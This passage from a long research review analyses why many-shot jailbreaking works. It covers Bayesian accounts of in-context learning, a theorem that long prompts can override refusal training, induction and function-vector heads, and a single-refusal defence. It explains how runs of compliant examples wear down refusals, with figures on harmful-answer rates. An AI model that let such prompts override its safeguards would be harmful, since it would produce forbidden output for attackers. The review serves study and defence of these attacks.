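Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with five sets of yes/no personality questions. Three sets covered psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), and two covered moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each question gave a statement and asked whether the model would say it. They used prompts with 0 to 128 examples and, for each length, averaged the probability of the answer that fit the trait or belief over 100 random prompts.

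The fitting answer was "yes" for half of the statements and "no" for the other half, so a model that always gave the same answer would have scored about 50%. These models scored nearly 100%, which required relating each new statement to the trait. This is good evidence that the examples convey something more abstract than a word to repeat.

The experimenters also changed the models' activations directly. In activation steering, they compared the average activations for answers that fit the trait with those for answers that didn't, and took the difference as a direction. They then added this direction, multiplied by a chosen strength m, to the activations at one layer of the network. Their full formula has an extra term for this:

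log odds = a · m + b + γ · N^(1−α)

The constant a measures how well the steering works. Because a·m doesn't depend on the examples, it acts like a change in the prior. In the extrovert case with prior odds of 1 to 1,000, adding 3 to the log odds raises the prior odds to about 1 to 50 and moves the switch from 26 examples to 12. Subtracting 3 delays the switch to 44 examples.

The measured curves moved in this way. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula's four constants separately for each model and question set, using 25 prompt lengths and 29 steering strengths. They left out a few neighboring strengths at a time and predicted the missing results from the rest. The predictions correlated with the measured probabilities at 0.98 on average for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. For the switch points, the correlations were 0.97, 0.91 and 0.97. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B,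 picked up the traits after a few examples, and the correlation was again 0.98.

The correlation of 0.98 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most of the measured probabilities lie near 0 or 1, and any S-shaped curve that rises in about the right place will correlate strongly with them. Predicting the switch points is a harder test, which the formula passed. But the held-out data differed from the rest in steering strength and not in the number of examples. The test therefore shows that steering and examples combine as predicted, not that someone could forecast a model's behavior on long prompts from measurements on short ones.

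Steering's additive effect on the log odds is the most informative result here. The shift must involve the trait itself, because a cruder cause, such as a push toward the word "yes", would have helped on half of the statements and hurt on the others. Steering might still act on a late stage of processing that has little to do with a prior. At large strengths, the models' answers drifted to 50%, even after long runs of examples, and in a further model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

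The formula also worked for a latent concept that was not a persona. Llama-3.1-8B labeled sentences of financial news as positive, neutral or negative after seeing examples in which the three labels had systematically swapped meanings. It needed many more examples to learn the new meanings than on the personality questions, but the formula's predictions of how often it would use the swapped labels correlated at 0.96 with the observed rates. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that the model already leaned toward, such as an interest in science or music.

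### A scaling law from Bayes' rule

A good fit means more when other formulas have had a chance to beat it. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, ran such a contest. They derived a law for an ideal Bayesian learner that sees n examples of one task and has to predict the next. In its simplest form, with two candidate tasks, the law is:

expected probability = (P₁^(n+1) · ρ₁ + P₂^(n+1) · ρ₂) / (P₁^n · ρ₁ + P₂^n · ρ₂)

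P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of an example like those in the prompt under each of the two tasks, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the tasks' priors. In the extrovert case, P₁ = 0.9, P₂ = 0.1 and ρ₁ is close to 0.001. With these values, the formula gives an outgoing answer a probability of 10% before any examples, 44% after three and 79% after four. Real models learn more slowly, so Arora and colleagues multiply n in the exponents by an efficiency coefficient, which they fit to the data.

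Arora and colleagues' efficiency coefficient discounts every example equally, so the evidence still grows in proportion to the number of examples and the remaining loss falls exponentially. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, later examples count for less than earlier ones. Both groups call their formulas Bayesian, and both formulas fit well, but evidence accumulates differently in each.

Arora and colleagues compared their law with the two power laws from Anil and colleagues and with a logistic curve. They trained transformers with up to 16 layers on a version of GINC in which the documents came equally often from five hidden Markov models, then measured each curve's typical error as a fraction of the average probability.

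| Formula | Error when fitted to the whole curve | Error when fitted to the first 5% and tested on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.0274 | 0.0621 |
| Power law with a delayed start | 0.0272 | 0.1138 |
| Logistic curve | 0.0268 | 0.0814 |
| Bayesian law | 0.0279 | 0.0493 |

Of the four laws, the Bayesian law best predicted the rest of a curve from its beginning, but it had the largest error when fitted to the whole curve. Extrapolation is the harder test, because a formula with the wrong shape can often still match the data used to fit it. The differences in the first column are also tiny.

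Some constants in the Bayesian law are also supposed to represent the model's priors, so the researchers could check them against the training data, which no power law allows. The five processes were equally common in that data, and the priors the researchers recovered from the networks' behavior were noisy but roughly equal. This rough agreement gives some reason to trust the law when Arora and colleagues use it to ask whether fine-tuning changes a model's prior or its knowledge of a task.

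The advantage was less visible in real language models. On seven models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, average errors ranged from 0.160 for the logistic curve to 0.168 for the power law, with the Bayesian law at 0.163. Most differences weren't statistically significant. Arora and colleagues conclude that real models' behavior is compatible with Bayesian inference, but say they haven't proved that the models are Bayesian learners.

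### Can enough evidence always overcome the prior?

In the two-hypothesis formula, no prior above zero can hold out forever, because the evidence grows without limit. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a theorem to this effect for unwanted behavior in general. They treat the text that a model produces as a mixture of two components:

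P = w · P₋ + (1 − w) · P₊

P₋ is a source of text that shows the unwanted behavior, P₊ is a better-behaved source, and w is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. Every sentence has a score for the behavior, from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good).

The theorem rests on two main assumptions. The first is that the average score of P₋ stays at or below some negative value s after any prompt whatsoever. The second is that, however much text from P₋ has come before, the next sentence from P₋ is on average more probable under P₋ than under P₊, by more than some fixed amount β in log-likelihood. Under these assumptions, there is a prompt that brings the average score of the whole model below s + ε, for any positive ε. The length that the theorem guarantees, in sentences, is:

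(1/β) · (log 1/w + log 1/ε + log 4)

With β = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, this comes to 21 sentences for a weight of one in a thousand and 35 for a weight of one in a million. As in the discounted formula, the number depends on the starting weight only through its logarithm. In this theory, training that makes a behavior extremely rare therefore offers limited protection. The theorem would not apply if training removed the behavior completely.

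Any distribution can be split into two parts, so whether the theorem applies to a model depends on the two assumptions. It is doubtful that any part of a model's behavior stays bad after every possible prompt. The theorem also shows only that some prompt works, not that a given list of examples will, so it makes many-shot jailbreaking unsurprising without explaining any particular case.

The fixed β is the assumption that matters most for the comparison with experiments, because the measured power laws suggest that later examples count for less. Wolf and colleagues show in an appendix that the evidence per sentence may instead decline as a power law. If the nth example adds evidence proportional to 1/n^α, the total grows without limit when α is 1 or less. When α is greater than 1, the total has a ceiling, so no number of examples could overcome a low enough prior.

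Wolf and colleagues could not extract P₋ and P₊ from a real model, so they tested the theory with stand-ins. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to be disagreeable and treated it as P₋. As prompts grew longer, the ordinary chat model's predictions converged on those of the fine-tuned copy, as the theory predicts. This result is weaker evidence than a test on the real components, because the fine-tuned copy may differ from anything inside the original model.

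Their theory also treats the model's own replies in a conversation as evidence. A polite refusal early in a conversation counts in favor of P₊ and makes further refusals more likely, so the same inference that breaks down refusals in a many-shot prompt should help maintain them in an ordinary chat.

### How much the fits prove

Bigelow and colleagues discount the evidence by an amount that Bayes' rule doesn't determine. A discount could be rational, because answers from a single source partly repeat each other, but they take theirs from measured power laws and fit its size. A formula with four adjustable constants can describe an S-shaped curve even if nothing inside the model weighs evidence.

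The formula also doesn't reproduce the power law that its discount comes from. In the worked example with prior odds of 1 to 1,000, going from 64 examples to 128 reduces the negative log-likelihood of the target about three-thousandfold. A power law with an exponent of 0.3 would reduce it by 19%. The experiments could hardly detect this difference, because the probabilities involved all lie between 99.7% and almost exactly 100%. The formula is best understood as describing where a model switches and how quickly, not what happens long after the switch.

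Another difficulty is that Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to averages over 100 prompts, and they acknowledge that it describes these averages better than the raw data. If the model switched abruptly on each prompt, but after a different number of examples, the average would still rise in a smooth S-shape. The gradual change of belief could therefore appear in the average without occurring in any single run of the model.

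A more direct test is whether a model's predictions obey the rules of probability. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests one of these rules, the martingale property. If a model has seen 50 tosses of a possibly biased coin, it should give toss 51 and toss 60 the same chance of heads, because it has no information that distinguishes them. The model then generates tosses 51 to 59 itself before predicting toss 60. These tosses add no information about the coin, so the prediction, averaged over many generated series, should stay the same. If the average drifts, the model's own output has shifted its predictions, which violates the martingale property.

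Falck and colleagues ran this test on versions of GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral, and compared each with a true Bayesian calculation. Given 50 coin tosses, most models passed when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 was the main exception. When they generated 100 more, failures became frequent. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, all the models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main version of the test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also deviated on a text version about patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

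Falck and colleagues also measured how quickly the models became more certain as they saw more data. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 gained certainty more slowly than a Bayesian learner would. The researchers conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

That conclusion holds for exact Bayesian inference on data whose order is irrelevant. It matters less for many-shot jailbreaking. Falck and colleagues point out that small errors build up when a model generates long sequences. With a 1% chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. In many-shot jailbreaking, the prompt supplies the examples and only one answer is measured, so such errors don't build up across examples.

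Order also usually matters in real text. A biography that has just mentioned a nationality is unlikely to mention another one next, and even the ideal learner in Xie and colleagues' theory can be sensitive to the order of examples. A model could therefore reason perfectly about ordinary documents and still fail a test designed for coin tosses, where order doesn't matter. But this defense also weakens the claim that the model is Bayesian, which rules out less the more freely one can choose the model's supposed assumptions.

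Chlon, Rashidi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization*, accept that the failures refute an exact equivalence but argue that a model's predictions can still stay close to a Bayesian reference. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) drops the assumption that order doesn't matter and applies the martingale property to the sequence of a model's own answers. If the property holds for that sequence, the model's predictions converge as it produces more answers.

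In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) ask which assumptions would make in-context learning Bayesian, rather than whether it is Bayesian. They trained small transformers from scratch on artificial tasks, where they could compare the networks' predictions with exact Bayesian calculations. In one task, each training sequence listed balls drawn from one of a fixed number of urns, and the network had to predict the next ball.

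A Bayesian could approach this task in two ways. The first is to assume that the balls come from an urn seen in training and work out which one. The second is to allow for any possible urn and estimate its contents from the balls drawn so far. The trained networks mostly matched one of these strategies or fell between them. They matched the first when training had included few urns and the second when it had included many. With an intermediate number, longer training could move a network from the second strategy to the first.

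To predict which strategy a network would use, Wurgaft and colleagues weighed how well each strategy fit the training data against how complicated it was. They also assumed that evidence from training accumulates at a declining rate. The discount in Bigelow and colleagues' formula comes from this assumption, but it applies to examples in a prompt rather than to the amount of training. With three fitted constants, the theory closely predicted the networks' outputs, including under training conditions that weren't used for fitting. The rank correlation on the urn task was 0.97.

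These results are stronger evidence for Bayesian behavior than a curve fitted to averages, because the researchers knew the correct calculation and compared the networks' outputs with it. However, the networks were tiny, and two strategies accounted for nearly all their behavior. The studies are also not fully independent, since Noah Goodman of Stanford co-wrote this one, the one by Bigelow and colleagues, and the one by Arora and colleagues.

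The two strategies correspond to different ways a many-shot prompt could work. The model might recognize a kind of speaker it knows from training, or it might estimate a new rule from the examples. The swapped sentiment labels look more like a new rule, which could be why they took so many more examples. But they would also take many more if the model already knew this kind of puzzle from training and gave it a very low prior probability.

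Even if a network's predictions matched Bayes' rule perfectly, the match would show only what the network computes, not how it does so. Zhou and colleagues' survey covers several proposed mechanisms, including one in which the network in effect trains briefly on the examples as it reads them. Later studies found that the resemblance to training is weak in real models. The survey also describes an experiment by Edelman and colleagues (2024), who trained small transformers on sequences in which each token depended on the one before. The transformers developed attention heads that found earlier occurrences of the current token and counted which tokens had followed them. The transformers' predictions came close to the Bayesian optimum.

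## What do the model's attention heads do with the examples?

Edelman and colleagues saw small transformers develop a version of induction heads, which are attention heads that make whatever followed a token earlier in the text more likely to follow it again. A many-shot prompt repeats one pattern hundreds of times, so these heads are a plausible cause of the jailbreak. They are also among the few parts of a language model that researchers understand in detail.

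### How an induction head works

If each word in "Mia likes tea and Mia" is one token, a transformer can predict the next word, "likes", in three steps.

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies the identity of each token into the position after it. The position of "likes" then holds its own word and also the information that "Mia" came just before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the final "Mia" with the previous-word information at every earlier position. Only the position of "likes" matches, so the head attends to it.
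3. The head copies the word at that position into its output, which makes "likes" more probable as the next word.

The comparison fails without the first step, because "likes" and the second "Mia" initially share no information. The task therefore takes two layers of attention, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains. The rule doesn't depend on the specific words, so it also works on sequences that never occurred in training.

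The rule can also make predictions worse. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked at predictions for the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter". Once a model had developed induction heads, it gave "Potter" a lower probability because it predicted "Dursley" again.

### Causes in small models, correlations in large ones

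Olsson and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, proposed that induction heads produce most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They studied 34 models and ran more than 50,000 tests in which they removed an attention head. They measured in-context learning as the difference in negative log-likelihood between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, which is larger when a model gains more from the extra context.

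In models with at least two layers, the difference rose abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gives a typical 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives a typical 50th one. Induction heads formed in the same short period. One-layer models never formed induction heads and developed little in-context learning.

To test whether the heads cause the improvement, the researchers changed the network so that each position also carried information about the previous token, which makes induction possible in a single layer. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and models with more layers developed it earlier than usual. Removing induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning.

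The evidence is weaker for larger models. Most transformers also have layers called MLPs, which process each position separately, and in-context learning could depend on how these layers interact with attention. Olsson and colleagues had no removal tests for their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. They showed only that induction heads and in-context learning appeared at about the same time, sometimes using just 15 snapshots of the whole training run. They acknowledge that models may learn to combine layers in general at that point, which would make both induction heads and other mechanisms possible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how AI models work internally, still cites removal tests in the attention-only model as the causal evidence and describes the mechanism in larger models as more complex.

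### From copying words to matching questions

Literal copying cannot answer a new question, so it can't explain the models' nearly perfect scores on Bigelow and colleagues' evenly balanced yes/no questions. Suppose a colon comes before every answer. In a prompt with a hundred examples, about fifty of the earlier colons would be followed by "yes" and fifty by "no". At the last colon, an induction head that copied from all of them equally would do no better than guessing.

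A questionnaire where every example answer is "yes" would not reveal this difference, because the model could give the expected answer by copying an earlier one. With open-ended questions, copying would reproduce the answer to an earlier question instead of answering the new one.

Olsson and colleagues found attention heads in their 13-billion-parameter model that copied random sequences literally but also matched text more abstractly. When the model processed the same sentence in English, French and German, one of these heads attended to the word in an earlier version whose meaning came next, even where the word order differed.

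Another head worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3". Each line paired a month or color with an animal or fruit, and the number labeled the combination. At the colon of a new line, the head put about 65% of its attention on the numbers of earlier lines with the same combination. If the four combinations are equally common, spreading attention evenly over the earlier numbers would put about 25% there.

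Olsson and colleagues compare this to a nearest-neighbor method, which finds the most similar earlier case and copies its outcome. On the extroversion questionnaire, "Do you enjoy giving speeches?" would match an earlier question about speaking at parties and get the same answer, "yes". "Do you prefer to spend evenings alone?" would match a different question, whose answer was "no". A longer list is more likely to contain a close match, which would explain why a hundred examples work better than ten. However, the researchers picked these heads to illustrate what some heads can do, so we can't tell from them how much of the model's behavior depends on such heads.

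### Heads that copy false answers

*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) was an early study of heads of this kind when the examples were wrong. It gave models up to 40 labeled texts from 14 classification datasets. In some prompts it swapped the labels consistently, so that every positive review might carry the label "negative". With 40 examples, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, was 28 percentage points less accurate with swapped labels than with correct ones. The model increasingly chose the label that the swap called for, so its errors weren't random.

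The researchers then read off the answer each layer's activations would give if the remaining layers were skipped. The false labels made almost no difference in GPT-J's early layers. The predictions diverged between layers 13 and 14, out of 28, and after that accuracy rose with correct labels and fell with false ones. Switching off the attention heads in the later layers raised accuracy on the prompts with swapped labels from 37% to 48%, and lowered it on the prompts with correct labels by only about one point.

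Halawi and colleagues traced part of this to individual heads that attended to the labels of similar earlier examples and copied them. Removing five of these heads, about 1% of the model's total, closed an average of 39% of the gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with false ones. Most of the gap remained, so these five heads can't be the whole mechanism.

The task in these prompts was to label short texts, so there was no refusal to override, and most of the models had no safety training. The finding therefore doesn't show that, in jailbreaking, a refusal forms in the middle layers before late heads override it.

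Later work also suggests that the heads do more than copy. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts where the answer to every sum was one too high. The model can't copy the answer to a new sum, but some of its heads pass along the rule "add one". The paper also identifies two other groups of heads that help process false examples. It warns that removing such heads could damage useful abilities, because they contribute to tasks such as solving ciphers and adding in base 8.

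### The task as a single vector

Heads that pass along a rule would work differently from heads that look up similar cases. In 2023, two research groups found that a language model can condense the task its examples show into one vector, a list of numbers within its activations.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the model should answer "Yellow". They replaced "Corn" with an unrelated word, "Plum", and saved the activations at the last arrow in a middle layer. They then gave the model only "Corn →", with no examples, and inserted the saved activations at the arrow. Across 18 tasks and several models, this preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy the models had with the examples, compared with only 10–20% when they had neither the examples nor the saved activations.

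Nearest-neighbor matching does not easily explain this result. The saved vector comes from a prompt about plums, so the model can't have produced it by searching for examples similar to corn. The vector must contain information about the task in general.

Hendel and colleagues also tested what a model does when the vector and the examples are for different tasks. In one test, they gave it examples of naming the next letter of the alphabet but inserted the vector for changing a letter to upper case. The model followed the vector 77% of the time, and 78% and 95% of the time in two other tests. The tasks were simple, though, and every answer was a single token.

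In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) traced a similar vector to particular attention heads. They recorded each head's average output on prompts with correct examples. Then they shuffled the example answers, so that the prompt no longer showed a task, and replaced one head's output with its recorded average. If this made the correct answer more probable, that head must carry information about the task. In GPT-J, they added up the average outputs of the ten most influential of the 448 heads and called the sum a function vector.

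The table gives the accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and French translation, before and after Todd and colleagues added the vector.

| Model | No examples | No examples, vector added | Shuffled answers | Shuffled answers, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
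| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These percentages cover only questions that the models answered correctly when given ten proper examples. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When prompted with "When I think of the word X, it usually means", GPT-J produced the antonym of X 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 68% of the time with it. Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect, so the later layers apparently have to process it before it becomes an answer.

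*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) finds that task vectors and function vectors capture similar information, and that both work mainly when taken from the colon just before an answer. A model that has read a hundred extrovert answers would then reassemble the information about how to answer before each new answer. The paper also reports that function vectors did not yet make Gemma 3 models perform a task without examples, so the method doesn't work equally well on all models.

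A function vector resembles the steering direction that Bigelow and colleagues added to their models' activations. Both change the answer even when no example supports the change. The task heads plausibly supply the evidence in Bigelow and colleagues' formula. However, the function-vector experiments used about ten examples and don't show how the vector changes as a prompt grows to hundreds.

### Comparing the two kinds of heads

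Induction heads and function-vector heads both attend to earlier answers, so a study that removes one kind may partly remove the other. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, separated the two kinds in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They identified induction heads by their attention on repeated sequences of random tokens, and function-vector heads using Todd and colleagues' method.

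The top 2% of heads for induction and the top 2% for function vectors had no overlap in seven of the models and only 5–15% in the rest. The two properties were still related, because in most models a typical function-vector head scored higher on induction than 90–95% of all heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore spared heads that scored high on one measure when they removed the top heads on the other. They replaced the removed heads' outputs with average values, then tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples each.

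In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy, while removing the induction heads reduced it about as little as removing random heads. In the smallest model, the two kinds of heads mattered about equally, so results from small transformers may not hold for larger ones.

The comparison is somewhat biased toward function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt used separate tasks for selection and testing, but they selected these heads because they improved performance on tasks with examples, so it is unsurprising that removing them hurt performance on other such tasks. The small effect of removing induction heads is more informative, since this selection can't explain it.

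Olsson and colleagues could still be right about what they measured, which was the difference in a model's loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. When Yin and Steinhardt used that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank in larger models. Predicting the next word of a long document and performing a task from ten examples are different abilities, though researchers have called both "in-context learning".

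In many-shot experiments, the probability of "yes" on a new personality question is a measure similar to Yin and Steinhardt's task accuracy, so function-vector heads probably matter more for it. The negative log-likelihood of a long answer also reflects phrases and formatting that earlier answers share, so induction heads could contribute much more to that score. These are inferences from simple tasks, because none of the head-removal tests involved refusals or hundreds of examples.

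The two mechanisms also seem to be related in how they develop. In the Pythia models, whose training snapshots are public, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, but the reverse never happened. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism, but they didn't test whether a model could develop function-vector heads without it.

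### Similar examples or the whole list?

If the model mostly looks up similar cases, its performance should depend mainly on the few examples closest to the final question, whereas if it learns the task, the other examples should matter too. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, tested this on harmless tasks with prompts of about 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. They removed either the 10% of examples most similar to the question or the 10% least similar, then divided the model's score without the dissimilar examples by its score without the similar ones. For instance, scores of 80% without the dissimilar examples and 64% without the similar ones would give a ratio of 1.25. A ratio near 1 means that similar examples matter no more than dissimilar ones.

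The ratio was clearly above 1 on classification tasks, such as identifying what a bank customer wants. It stayed clearly above 1 when the researchers replaced the similar examples with dissimilar ones that had the same labels, so missing labels can't explain the result. On mathematics, summarization and most reasoning tasks, the ratio was close to 1. Many-shot gains therefore come from retrieving similar examples on some tasks and from learning more broadly on others. Performance on translation and some science questions hardly improved with more examples.

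Yes/no personality questions are a form of classification, so the model could answer them largely by retrieval. Retrieval can't fully explain the results for forbidden requests, because Anil and colleagues found that the examples could affect a final question on a topic that none of them covered. The effect was weaker on most topics than with matching examples, and it didn't occur with every set of examples, but it grew with the number of examples. Looking up the closest example would help little with a new topic, whereas a general task such as "answer whatever the user asks" could carry over.

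### What averaging can explain

Anil and colleagues base their toy model on the function-vector findings. In the model, the early layers gather each example's information at that example's last token. A single head in a middle layer then averages this information by attending equally to all of the last tokens. The remaining layers answer the final question using only this average and the question. The head could be a function-vector head, and Anil and colleagues note that an induction head extending a repeated sequence is a special case.

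To keep the mathematics simple, suppose that the head outputs one number. Let vᵢ be its output if it attended only to example i. With n examples, the output is the average:

hₙ = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)/n

Let v be the mean output over all possible examples and σ² the variance. If the examples are independent, hₙ has mean v and variance σ²/n, so it varies less from prompt to prompt as n grows.

The rest of the network turns hₙ into a probability f(hₙ) for the answer in question. When hₙ is close to v, a second-order Taylor expansion approximates this probability using the slope f′ and the curvature f″ of the function at v:

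f(hₙ) ≈ f(v) + f′(v) · (hₙ − v) + ½ · f″(v) · (hₙ − v)²

Now average over many random prompts. The middle term disappears because hₙ is above v as much as below it. The average of (hₙ − v)² is the variance, σ²/n. What remains is:

average probability ≈ f(v) + f″(v) · σ²/(2n)

The gap between the average probability and its limit f(v) is thus proportional to 1/n. For outputs with many components, the product of curvature and variance becomes a sum over all pairs of components. The published derivation calls the expansion "first order", although it includes the curvature. It also leaves out the standard factor of one half, which doubles the calculated gap but doesn't change its 1/n form. If the limiting probability isn't zero, the gap between the negative log-likelihood and its limit is also proportional to 1/n.

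For example, let f(h) = 1/(1 + e^(−h)), v = 2 and σ² = 4. The limit is 88.1%, and the formula gives 86.5% for 10 examples and 87.9% for 100. With v = −2, the formula gives 13.5% for 10 examples and the limit is 11.9%, so adding examples makes the answer slightly less likely. Averaging away noise moves the model toward what the typical example implies. It doesn't explain why Claude 2.0's compliance with deceptive requests rose from 0.4% to 73%.

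The second mechanism in the same appendix is a better candidate for such a rise. Attention heads also give some attention to the marker at the very start of the text. Suppose that this marker gets w times as much attention as one example, and that attending to it alone would give the output s. Ignoring noise, the head's output is:

hₙ = (w · s + n · v)/(w + n)

If w is 50, the examples together receive 7% of the attention when there are 4 of them, 50% when there are 50, and 80% when there are 200. The model would stay close to its default at first and move toward the examples as they accumulate. The remaining distance to v is proportional to 1/(1 + n/w). The power-law variant that Anil and colleagues fitted to the psychopathy curves has the same form when its exponent is 1 and n_c equals w, but it describes a negative log-likelihood rather than an activation.

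Anil and colleagues left both mechanisms for later work to test. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) partly tested them in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* by intervening on the flow of information in Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, during five tasks. They found that the higher layers combine information from the separate examples to identify the task, but that in the lower layers, earlier examples have already influenced how the model represents later ones. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) also conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples, but describes the mechanism as poorly understood.

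The examples' influence on each other matters because the derivation assumes they are independent. If every pair of outputs has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). The σ²ρ term doesn't shrink as n grows, so thousands of examples would still leave some noise.

### Do the examples act like temporary training?

Another account of the same process compares reading examples to training on them. In fine-tuning, an algorithm called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to reduce its error on some examples. Attention can imitate one such step without changing any weights, at least in a very simple case.

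Consider a model with a single weight matrix W that predicts Wx for an input x. Its error on example i, with input xᵢ and correct output yᵢ, is eᵢ = yᵢ − Wxᵢ. One step of gradient descent on the squared errors, with step size η, changes the prediction for a new input x to:

Wx + η · Σ eᵢ · (xᵢ · x)

The sum adds up each example's error, weighted by how similar the example's input is to the new one. A simplified attention head can compute exactly this sum by attending to each example in proportion to that similarity. Researchers found in 2022 that transformers trained from scratch on linear regression learned a procedure much like gradient descent, according to Hendel and colleagues.

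Hendel and colleagues also point out that this work typically involves elementary tasks, and that it is unclear what the equivalent would be for a language model performing a more complex task. Real attention heads also differ from the simplified one in that their weights are always positive and add up to one. According to Zhou and colleagues' survey, later studies found only a weak resemblance to training in real language models.

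Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, apply the idea to many-shot jailbreaking. They placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 examples of compliance before a harmful request that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct normally refuse. They then projected the activations at the last token onto a two-dimensional map made from harmful and harmless requests without examples. With one example, the activations lay among the harmful requests. As examples were added, the activations moved steadily across the map, and with 16 they lay among the harmless requests.

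This is useful evidence that the change inside the model is gradual, at least over this range. It doesn't show that the model now treats the request as harmless, because the map keeps only two dimensions and a position on its harmless side could just as well reflect that the model is about to answer.

Activations also drift in conversations unrelated to training on harmful data. Anil and colleagues replaced the user and assistant labels in sample conversations with unrelated words such as "banana" and "orange". Over the first few exchanges, the activations at these words came to resemble those at the normal labels. Repeating Chen and colleagues' measurement with 16 harmless examples would show how much of the drift they found is specific to examples of compliance.

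Chen and colleagues go further and claim that reading the examples is functionally equivalent to fine-tuning on them. Their argument doesn't establish this. It has two parts, and the first relies on an identity from earlier work. If the context changes the input to an MLP layer from A to A + ΔA, the layer with weights W produces the same result as a layer with different weights that still receives A:

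W(A + ΔA) = (W + WΔA · Aᵀ/‖A‖²) · A

The identity is correct, but it holds for any context, including random words. It shows that we can describe a context's effect as a change in weights, but not that training on the examples would produce the same change.

In the second part, Chen and colleagues define the new activation as the one that would follow from a small step of gradient descent on the examples. They use a first-order approximation to show that such a step shifts the activation in proportion to the gradients. That is true of any small enough step, but their definition assumes what they set out to prove. The approximation also requires the step to be small, which is doubtful for a change that turns a refusal into compliance. Their formula also averages the gradients over the examples instead of adding them, so with a fixed step size and similar examples, it would predict about the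 same shift for 16 examples as for one, contrary to the drift they measured.

Chen and colleagues also tested a defense, adding a single example of a refused request at the very end of the prompt, after the real request. On HarmBench, with 32 examples of compliance in the prompt, this lowered the rate of harmful answers from 63.5% to 4.2% for the Llama model and from 39.5% to 3.5% for the Qwen model. The models still answered harmless requests. On one set of harmless requests that can look harmful, the Llama model's refusal rate rose only from 9.0% to 9.2%, and its score on school mathematics fell by 0.3 points.

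The starting rates are less certain than these decimals suggest. The paper's main results give 39.5% for the Qwen model at 32 examples, but its description of longer prompts gives 22.0% at 32 examples and 39.5% only at 256. The Llama model's rate peaked at 64 examples in the longer-prompt comparison, so adding more examples didn't keep increasing it.

Chen and colleagues explain the defense as a training step in the opposite direction, with a gradient large enough to cancel the others. But the defense's success depended heavily on where the refusal appeared. The Llama model still gave harmful answers 58.0% of the time when the refusal came at the start of the prompt, and 42.5% when it came in the middle. A sum of gradients is the same in any order, so the first-order account predicts no such difference. The order of examples can matter in real training, but only through effects that this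 approximation leaves out.

Their formula also adds the refusal's effect to the activations at the request. These models process text from left to right, so a later example can't change the activations at an earlier request and can only affect what comes afterward, when the model produces its answer. A simpler explanation is that attention heads give the refusal more weight than older answers because it is the most recent one in the prompt.

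A direct test of the equivalence would fine-tune a model on a set of examples and compare its activations with those of the original model prompted with the same examples. Wolf and colleagues came closer to this test when they found that a chat model's predictions converged on those of a copy fine-tuned to be disagreeable. But two models that learned the same behavior in different ways can make similar predictions.

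## Does the model switch to a different character?

An attention head could pass on something as narrow as a rule for answering from a hundred examples, or something as broad as a representation of a person. On the simulation view, it often passes on a representation of a person. A language model learns to imitate the people and characters in its training text, because predicting their words depends on what they know and want. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A model can't continue this story plausibly without taking David's ambition into account.

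### An author and its characters

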